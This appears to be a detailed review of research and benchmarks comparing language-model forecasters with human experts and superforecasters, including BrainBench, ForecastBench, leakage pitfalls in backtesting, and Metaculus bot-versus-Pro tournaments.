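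*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, the best-known test of this kind. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts (the short summaries that open papers) that a leading journal had published in 2023. They rewrote each one to change the result but keep the background and methods the same. For example, they might turn an increase into a decrease or swap the roles of two brain regions. The task was to pick the real abstract. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of each version and counted the more probable version as the model's choice, rather than asking the model for an answer.

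The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The human average rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from people who rated their knowledge of that topic in the top fifth. Every model beat the human average, including small ones with 7 billion adjustable numbers. Base models, which are trained only to predict the next word and so are strictly imitators, did better than the versions adapted for conversation.

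The human figure is an average of individual answers, the easiest human standard to beat. A vote among several experts on each abstract might have scored higher. The models were not simply reproducing the experts' judgments, though. How hard a case was for a model had a correlation of only 0.15 with how hard it was for people, compared with an average of 0.75 between pairs of models.

Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models had memorised the abstracts. A model assigns high probability to text it has memorised, even when that text is hard to compress by ordinary means. The BrainBench abstracts did not show this pattern, though the Gettysburg Address did. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier ones were more likely to have appeared online beforehand. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published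 neuroscience, leaving out the test papers and all preprints (papers posted before formal publication), and it still beat the experts.

It is less clear what information the models used. Their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers showed them only the sentences with the altered result, so they must have drawn on the background and methods. But scientists write abstracts after they know the result, so the opening sentences may hint at the finding. People taking the test could have used the same hints, but someone forecasting a future event has no introduction written by a person who already knows the outcome.

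*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up study, trained models on scientific text printed backwards. These models also did very well on BrainBench, so they did not need to read the literature in the order people do to learn from it.

*SciPredict* (2026) is a broader test, covering 405 prediction tasks from recent work in physics, biology and chemistry, and its results were less favourable to both models and human experts. Models got between 14% and 26% right and experts about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at knowing which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on tasks they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The BrainBench models had also been right more often when they were confident, but Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between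 the probabilities of two texts, which requires someone to have already written out the possible results.

### Which research idea will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) thought that picking out an altered abstract was too easy. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, they gave people and models a description of each of two research ideas, without results, and asked which idea had done better on a set of standard tests. The ideas might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, for example. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, and used 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 newer, hand-checked pairs for testing.

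Before further training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, even when it could search for earlier papers, and other leading models of the time did little better. A model was marked right only if it picked the winning idea with the two ideas shown in either order. Further training on the older pairs, using only the label of the winning idea, raised GPT-4.1 to 77%. Training it on its own written reasoning from cases where that reasoning had led to the right answer did not help.

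Twenty-five researchers in language technology judged 45 pairs from their own specialities, five people to a pair. Each judgment took about nine minutes. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers for each topic, picked after the fact, were right on 27. With only 45 pairs, the system's lead over the best researchers could easily be luck, and its lead over the majority vote could be too.

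The vote failed mainly because the experts had little skill to pool. Individual researchers agreed with the majority of their own group 75% of the time, only slightly more often than the 69% expected if five people tossed coins.

Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Papers usually report that a new method beats older ones, so a system could do well by always choosing the newer idea, but accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the system more likely to choose them. It slightly favored longer and more complicated ideas.

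The strictest check used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this result alone is weak evidence.

Wen and colleagues' system does more than imitate, since its training rewarded it for identifying what had worked. Its success counts against the premise that nothing added after the initial training makes a difference, but doesn't show how well the system would have done with the initial training alone. Two studies from 2026 also count against that premise. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, small models with this kind of training matched or beat the leading general models at choosing the better idea. A team at Amazon and several universities collected more than 2,600 records of AI experiments for *Language Models as AI Research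 World Models*. Giving a model the lessons of earlier experiments improved its ranking of untried ones, in some cases by more than switching to a different model did. These lessons came from measured results, which a collection of researchers' opinions would not contain.

### Predicting how people respond

Imitating people can be a direct way to forecast in the social sciences, because the outcome of an experiment is often what people say. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such an experiment, some participants read a message and others do not, and the treatment effect is the difference in their answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as a series of imaginary Americans would, with and without the message,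 and used the difference between the simulated groups as its prediction. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85.

The final version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation between its predictions and the actual results stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. On 15 very large experiments, each comparing many treatments, the correlations were lower but again similar to those of pooled experts.

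But GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, notes Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, in a commentary. Correlation does not measure this exaggeration, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Bickley also notes that the model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone, which suggests that the model and the people made partly different errors.

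*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) also found that GPT-4 predicted about as well as experts, in this case on a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Both GPT models had learned by imitating human text, so training on human writing cannot by itself determine how well a model predicts.

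*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested models on messages about climate change and found that lifelike simulated answers do not guarantee accurate predictions. The errors varied widely between messages. Attitudes and behaviour were much more closely connected in the simulated people than in real people, where the connection was weak. A model may be better at imitating what people say about themselves than at predicting what they do.

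Later models have estimated effect sizes better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their trials and asked how large the effects would be. The models could not search the web, and each forecast only papers whose results came out after its training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between people. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers.

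Vivalt fitted a line relating the forecasts to the results. The slope for GPT-6 Astra was 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean that the model did not systematically exaggerate or understate results as its forecasts got larger. She also asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of them did. A model's error tended to be larger when it gave a wider range. The study compares the models with simple statistical rules. No people forecast the same trials, so it doesn't show how economists would have done.

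### From a best move to a calibrated probability

A chess player has to choose one move, so a model loses nothing by putting all its probability on the best one, but doing the same when forecasting an event worsens its score. Suppose a model correctly gives "yes" a probability of 60%. At a temperature near zero, it answers "yes" with certainty, and its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40.

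A milder change of temperature can help. When there are only two outcomes, sampling at temperature *τ* raises the odds to the power 1/*τ*. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, so a 60% forecast becomes 69%. This is a form of extremizing, so it harms a forecast that was already right. Developers can't use the majority-vote theorem to choose the temperature, so they have to compare earlier forecasts with what happened.

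Forecasters can get most of the benefit of a vote by averaging instead. Proposition 1 applies when a model's reward depends on a single sampled answer, so it does not rule out a gain from a scaffold that averages many stated probabilities. Averaging removes slips, such as misreading a deadline, without forcing the answer towards 0% or 100%.

Even an unaltered mixture of human writing may be badly calibrated, because people often write verdicts instead of probabilities. If ten columnists each think that a candidate has a 60% chance, all ten may write that she will win. A model that imitated them perfectly would then give "she will win" a probability near 100%, which accurately predicts what the columnists write but is overconfident as a forecast of the election.

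Tests that require a choice between two options cannot detect such overconfidence. A system that picks the right abstract 81% of the time gets the same mark whether it gives each choice a probability of 51% or 99%. If it gave 99% every time, its Brier score would be 0.19, compared with 0.15 if it gave 81%. Vivalt's ranges are closer to tournament forecasts because they can be too narrow or too wide.

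Experiments are also easier to predict than many world events, partly because a registered trial comes with a written plan and journals hold the results of many similar trials. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate for trials with longer plans. By contrast, a question about whether a particular minister will resign by June has few close precedents, and the decisive evidence may be a news story from last week, which a model without a search tool has no access to.

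## Benchmarks: from below the crowd to level with superforecasters

Testing a forecaster on future events means waiting for them to happen, so most early comparisons of language models with human crowds used questions whose answers were already known. Researchers picked a past date, gave the model only information from before that date, and compared its forecast with what people had predicted at the time. This method, called backtesting, gives results within hours, but it also led to some exaggerated claims.

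### Tests on past questions

In early 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested models on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. All the questions opened after 1 June 2023, by which time the models' training data had ended. Without help, most models did about as well as saying 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Halawi's team then trained a version of GPT-4 for the task and built a system around it that searched for news, produced forecasts and combined them. This system scored 0.179 and the platforms' crowd forecasts scored 0.149 on the same questions, so it closed about 70% of the gap between always saying 50% and the crowd.

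One weakness was that the models seldom gave a probability below 5%, even when the evidence justified it. But a weighted average of the system's forecast and the crowd's scored better than either alone.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, published a critique of this paper and three others from 2024. It disclosed a conflict of interest, because much of its work would be obsolete if a simple program built around a chatbot could outdo human forecasters. FutureSearch thought Halawi's paper was the best of the four but objected to its claim that the system "nears" the crowd. The paper treats a difference of 0.02 as large, and the gap between the system and the crowd was 0.03.

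The boldest claim came in September 2024, when *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for AI Safety, described a bot called FiveThirtyNine as superhuman. The bot consisted of GPT-4o, a search tool and a long prompt instructing the model to list reasons for and against an event, weigh them, and check its answer. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the bot was right 87.7% of the time and the crowd 87.0%, a difference of about one question. The team used "superhuman" to mean roughly as accurate as a crowd, because crowds outperform most individuals.

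Such percentages usually ignore how confident each forecast was. On Brier scores, which account for confidence, the bot did worse than the crowd (0.0999 against 0.0952), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses. The bot beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a forecaster's probabilities with one fitted formula. The team did not scale the crowd's forecasts. Halawi informally tested the bot on other questions and could not reproduce the result.

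### How the answer gets into the test

FutureSearch and other critics also suspected leakage, which happens when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests whether a model could have predicted the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. The researcher sets the forecast date at 30 September 2024, picks a model whose training data ended earlier, and asks how likely the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo is to win. The scaffold searches for web pages published before October. One page is dated 14 January 2024, but someone updated it after the Nobel committee announced the prize in October, and it now mentions the group's win. The model reads the page, answers 99% and gets a nearly perfect score without having predicted anything.

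Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found such a page when they searched for the group's name with the dates restricted. They also found subtler hints. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. The pages may have been old, but they were ranked by a search engine from after the pandemic began. Deleting pages that mention later events doesn't fully solve the problem, because an earlier version of a deleted page may have pointed to the wrong answer. The human forecasters would have read that version and been misled, while the model never sees it.

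A model's training data can also extend past the cutoff its developers state. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, and when asked about a meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi, the model answered that it had no record of one. Paleka and colleagues then told it that its cutoff was November, and it gave the correct date, 15 November. The two governments did not announce the meeting until 8 November. This is not quite proof, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

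Even the choice of questions can give away answers. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher who collects only settled questions in 2025 can include this one because she died in 2022. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been settled by 2025, and a model can deduce "no" from the date of the test. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's data, and at least 10% in another data set, have this kind of flaw. Questions written afterwards from news stories can be worse. One asked whether a body would turn up in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would think of asking beforehand.

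Small amounts of leakage matter when scores are close. The Center for AI Safety's bot led the crowd by 0.0018 after scaling, which adds up to 0.32 points of squared error over 177 questions. If a leaked page had raised the bot's forecast from 40% to 100% for an event that happened, that change alone would have cut its total squared error by 0.36, more than the entire lead. Nobody has shown that this occurred.

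### Ahead of the crowd, behind the experts?

Janna Lu, an economist at George Mason University, took more care over leakage in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. She gave 12 models 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, with short summaries of news articles. She collected the news for 334 questions afterwards, filtering it by date. She collected the news for the other 130 on the day each question opened, when no later news existed. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 on the first set and 0.138 on the second. If leaked news had helped the model much, the first score should have been clearly better.

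Lu concluded that the best models had passed the human crowd but were still far behind experts. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it looks. Her crowd score of 0.149 comes from Halawi's study, which used different questions from a different year. If Lu's questions were easier, o3 could have beaten 0.149 and still done worse than a crowd answering the same questions. Lu acknowledges that scores on different question sets are not directly comparable.

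The experts were ten forecasters whom Metaculus had hired because of their good records. Lu gives their score as 0.0225 and o3's as 0.135, but the experts' figure is a median across questions and o3's is a mean, so the gap doesn't show that the experts were far ahead. The median Brier score can be far below the mean because there are many small penalties and a few very large ones. For example, if an expert says 85% on ten questions and is right on eight, each correct forecast scores 0.0225 and each wrong one 0.7225, so the median is 0.0225 and the mean is 0.163.

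The experts' actual mean was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered, worse than o3's mean on the full set. On the 41 questions they answered in the second set, their mean was 0.122, better than the best model's 0.131 on all 130. Because the experts answered only some of the questions, these comparisons are inexact and don't show who was better.

Lu also asked the models to forecast through fiction, by having them write a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which Nate Silver, the election forecaster, and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. With this prompt, o3 scored 0.199 on the main set, worse than the 0.135 it scored when asked for a forecast directly.

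A year after the first "superhuman" claim, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described another system as indistinguishable from superforecasters. The system scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats this and similar results as inconclusive and recommends testing such systems on future events.

### How ForecastBench works

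Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to prevent leakage by asking only about outcomes that are still unknown. A program updates the question bank every night and draws a new set from it every two weeks. AI developers get the set 24 hours before the deadline, so they have little time to tune their systems to it.

Half the questions are dataset questions, which the program generates from regularly updated statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. Another asked whether the Canadian swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. Forecasters may have to give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The program takes the other half, called market questions, from forecasting sites and prediction markets. One example is whether a human will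 set foot on Mars by 2030.

The human scores come from a single survey in July 2024. The table gives Brier scores from that first comparison. The overall score is the average of the two types.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median forecast) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
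| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead over the best model was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the public overall because its better results on dataset questions offset its worse results on market questions. Searching for news did not improve its score.

The market scores from 2024 partly measured agreement with human opinion, because many of the questions were still open. For these, Karger and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the platform's latest crowd forecast, so a forecaster who correctly disagreed with the crowd would lose points until the answer was known.

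### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, and new models answer new sets every two weeks. Raw Brier scores would reward whoever got the easier questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute later introduced an adjustment. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

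Suppose the average difficulty is 0.10. A forecaster who scores 0.18 on a question with difficulty 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.08. A forecaster who scores 0.03 on an easy question with difficulty 0.02 gets 0.11, which is worse. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates it from how well all the forecasters did.

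The comparison between people and new models depends on older models that have been compared with both. If superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats that same older model by 0.02 on the 2025 questions, then the new model is an estimated 0.01 behind the superforecasters, even though they have never answered the same questions.

This works only if the older model is as good in 2025 as in 2024. By then its training data are a year older, so it may know less about the events in question. If it has become 0.01 worse, half of the new model's apparent lead is due to the older model's ageing, and the true gap to the superforecasters is 0.02. According to *The copier line*, the institute limits this problem by leaving out models more than a year past the end of their training data when it estimates difficulty.

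People's published scores can also change, even though their forecasts are fixed. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August on the Brier Index, where higher is better. *The copier line* attributes the fall to the average difficulty in the formula, which had risen by more than a third as new questions came in. Scores from the same day can be compared, but a fall from one month to the next may not reflect worse forecasting.

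### From the public to the superforecasters

By October 2025 the public's median forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. This rank depends partly on how many systems compete, and developers can enter the same model with different prompts. But several models were now ahead of a crowd of ordinary people, which is one common meaning of "the average of human opinion". The Forecasting Research Institute had given these models no news or elaborate scaffolds, although many had access to the market price and some mostly repeated it.

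The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had scored 0.131, so the remaining gap of 0.02 was smaller than the 0.03 improvement between the two models. The superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always guessing 50%, and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%.

That month the institute opened the leaderboard to outside teams, who could use any method. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these teams had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One was Elon Musk's company xAI, which gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model web search and a tool for running code, asked it for eight forecasts and averaged them. The other was Cassi, a forecasting start-up, which used a longer procedure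 that split each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information, collected forecasts from several models and had another model review the reasoning.

In April 2026 the superforecasters were still first. On market questions they led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, Good Judgment reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The company grew out of Tetlock's tournament project and sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. It also noted that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March on a provisional table that covers only dataset questions, but three of them had fallen below by April as more questions resolved.

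The reversal was brief. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On the provisional table, 17 entries now ranked above them. Cassi's system was also the first to pass the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers harder because they often concern unusual events with few precedents.

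Most people had expected this to take longer. In 2024 Nate Silver put superhuman forecasting 15 or 20 years away. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's trend line from March 2026 pointed to May 2027, with a 95% range from April 2026 to May 2028. The systems reached a statistical tie within five months, though a tie is an easier target than the clear win the survey asked about.

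### A tie is not proof of equality

For each system, the institute calculated how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The probability was 41% for Cassi's system (p = 0.41), 15% and 16% for xAI's two entries, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Statisticians usually want a figure below 5% before they conclude there is a difference.

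A high figure can mean either that two forecasters are equally good or that there are too few data to tell them apart. If the superforecasters are better by 0.01, and the standard error of the measured gap (its typical random error) is also 0.01, the test would miss the difference about three times out of four. Errors of this size are realistic. In the 2024 survey, the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' overall score ran from 0.076 to 0.116, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.01.

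The market questions have the same problem. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017 on these questions, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022 on its own questions, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The two intervals overlap almost entirely. Cassi can narrow its interval by answering more questions, but the superforecasters' interval will stay wide until more of their 2024 questions resolve or they take a new test.

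To show that two forecasters are equally good, researchers have to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues did this in another of the 2024 papers that FutureSearch criticised. They compared the combined forecast of 12 models with that of a human crowd on about 30 questions, and counted the two as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. That margin is too wide to mean much. The public and the superforecasters differed by only 0.025 in ForecastBench, so they would count as equivalent too.

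Having more entries also makes it more likely that one will appear better than the superforecasters by luck. A system that is truly one standard error worse than the superforecasters has a 16% chance of appearing better. Among ten such systems with independent errors, there is an 82% chance that at least one does. One superforecaster in the February survey raised this objection, as Good Judgment reported in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

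Seventeen entries are ahead at once, which is hard to explain by luck in picking the best system. But the 17 results are not independent, because they all rely on the same human score from 2024. If the superforecasters had a bad week, or the difficulty adjustment makes their score look worse than it should, every entry looks better by comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that the systems had improved, but weaker evidence of exactly where the human level lies.

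### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, mainly objected that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. The institute had already listed this as a caveat, adding that the statistical link between the two grows less reliable with time. It had also written that the results fit parity better than a win for AI. The two organisations agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much the comparison shows.

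An old baseline doesn't automatically favour AI, because the superforecasters were predicting events that were then in the future, and the adjustment is supposed to make up for the different questions. It would put the humans at a disadvantage if superforecasters have improved since 2024, for example by using AI themselves, or if the adjustment has drifted. Developers have also had two years to study the dataset questions, whose templates and sources are public, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

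Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", but that is true only of the first half of the survey, before they began to share their forecasts. Its point about effort is stronger. Its smallest commercial jobs use at least 16 people per question, twice the survey's average, and those people can revise their forecasts as news comes in. If fuller teamwork had improved the superforecasters' March 2026 score of 0.086 by the roughly 10% seen in Tetlock's tournament, it would have been about 0.077. That could turn a tie into a narrow human lead, though the panel had already had some of the benefit of teamwork.

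Good Judgment objects to some of the questions, arguing that its clients would never hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city. AI systems have an advantage on questions with long records, because they can look up many statistics quickly. Some market questions are also of this kind, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

This objection weakens the claim that AI can replace experts on a new political crisis, but it gives much less support to the idea that models can only average human opinion. Hardly anybody publishes opinions on next month's riots in the Philippines or a regional bank's measure of expected inflation. A system that forecasts them well must be working from the numbers, or from general knowledge about how such numbers behave. On market questions, it could copy a human forecast. The dataset questions are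 therefore a better test of whether human opinion sets a ceiling on AI forecasts, even if good results on them are less impressive to Good Judgment's customers.

Good Judgment owns the trademark "Superforecaster" and has a commercial interest in its forecasters being better than language models. It reports that language models have not matched them in its own client work, though it says the sample is small. But most of its points about the benchmark can be checked against the institute's published methods.

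### Where the comparison stood in December 2026

The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace the two-year-old baseline, but no results had appeared by early December. In August, *The copier line* reported scores on market questions of 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters. The system had first taken the lead on 29 June, but no AI system had been shown to outperform the superforecasters overall.

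Several informed observers had changed their minds by then. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that they were now close, though he was by then working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. In November the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance on traditional questions. He cited the institute's July announcement as part of his evidence, and put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) published separate Metaculus results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which also showed no significant difference between the platform's best bots and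 its professionals.

ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment says most of its clients instead want a range of possible values or a choice among several outcomes. The institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the next election, are another gap. Alexander reports that when the institute tested such questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

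## Live tournaments between models and people

In a live tournament, people and models forecast the same questions in the same weeks, so comparing them doesn't require the statistical adjustment that ForecastBench needs to compare this year's models with people who answered other questions in 2024. As on ForecastBench, the answers can't leak to the models. But a season yields at most about a hundred shared questions, few enough that luck can decide the result.

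### Twelve models against 925 people

In a first live test in 2023, GPT-4 did not forecast significantly better than someone who answers 50% to every question. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a group of models would forecast better than a single model, as a group of people does compared with a single person.

"Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd" compared forecasts from 12 models with those of people in a public Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. In the tournament, 925 people made at least one forecast, on subjects ranging from conflict in the Middle East to literary prizes and air quality in India. The models ranged from GPT-4 to models with only 7 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 31 of the tournament's yes-or-no questions, three times each, within two days of the question opening. They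 then compared the median of all the models' answers to a question with the human median at that point.

The models' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20 and the people's had 0.19 (lower is better), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.85). The models' score was significantly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. However, the human forecasts were taken early. For 15 of the 31 questions, the researchers recorded the human median before Metaculus had shown it to the entrants, so people could not yet adjust to one another's views.

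The models leaned towards "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. This average overestimate of 12 points adds about 0.015 to the mean Brier score of the individual forecasts, and taking the median does not remove an error that most of the models share. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that this resembles acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because their test compares 1,007 forecasts with 50% rather than with what happened, and there were only 31 outcomes. If every event had a 57% chance, 14 or fewer would happen roughly one time in eight.

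In a second study, researchers asked two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, for a forecast, then showed them the human median and invited them to revise. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Both models made bigger revisions when their first forecast was further from the human median. But a plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median scored slightly better than the revised forecast, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

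### Bots against professionals

Since summer 2024, Metaculus has held a regular tournament for bots, programs that collect the questions and submit forecasts automatically. It first called the series AI Benchmarking and now calls it FutureEval. Anyone can enter, and hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

That season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Just over half were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Others asked for a range of values, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or for a choice among several outcomes. Ten Pro Forecasters also answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus selects Pros for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts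 and comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them.

Metaculus then compares a team of ten Pros with a team of ten bots. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picks the bots by ranking all of them on the questions that the Pros did not answer, because a ranking on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky on those questions. The first two tournaments used a more complicated rule, which in late 2024 selected a team of only one bot. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the early 2025 results for Metaculus, chose the simpler rule before they knew the outcome.

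The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Suppose the Pros give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 60%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) = −29. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) = +69. If 80% is the right probability, the bots can expect 0.8 × (−29) + 0.2 × 69, or about −9 per question.

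The last column of the table uses the same example to give a sense of scale. For events with a true chance of 80%, and with the Pros forecasting 80%, it shows the probability the bots would have to forecast to get each season's score on average.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Equivalent forecast when 80% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 58% |
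| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 60% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 51% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 73% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 77% |

The first four scores show no improvement, although better models came out during that year. One possible reason is that Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, which the bots handled badly. In the second quarter of 2025, they scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions but −23.2 on numerical ones and −32.9 on multiple choice. Luck is another possibility, since a true score of −15 lies within all four intervals.

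The bot team had seemed underconfident in the first tournament, but in late 2024 both sides were well calibrated. The Pros were ahead that season because they were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 26 points for the best bot.

The series has no score for the second half of 2025, but by spring 2026 the gap between the Pros and the bots had nearly closed. The Pros were still ahead on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and ahead on numerical ones (+3.47), though both figures come from few questions. Some bots gained points on numerical questions without forecasting better. When the answer had to be a whole number, they put all their probability on whole numbers,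 which is easy for a program but laborious for a person drawing a curve on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices bots doing this.

For summer 2026, Wilson reports a gap of 0.26 points in the Pros' favour, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Together, these figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, which is the basis for the approximate interval in the table. The summer result is therefore less precise than the spring one, even though it is closer to zero. A true lead of five points for either side would fit the data. The improvement since spring could be chance (p = 0.784), but the improvement since 2025 is far too large to be chance.

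### Individual Pros and individual bots

The Pros look stronger when everyone competes alone. In spring 2026 they took nine of the top ten places, and only two bots finished above the lowest-placed Pro. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. There were 274 bots and only ten Pros, so luck should have favored the bots. This is fairly good evidence that the best Pros were still ahead as individuals.

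The gap was smaller between teams than between individuals, probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more than the Pros. Each Pro could read the other nine forecasts before making their own, so an individual Pro's forecast already had some of the benefit of a group. Most of the bots worked without seeing one another's answers. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

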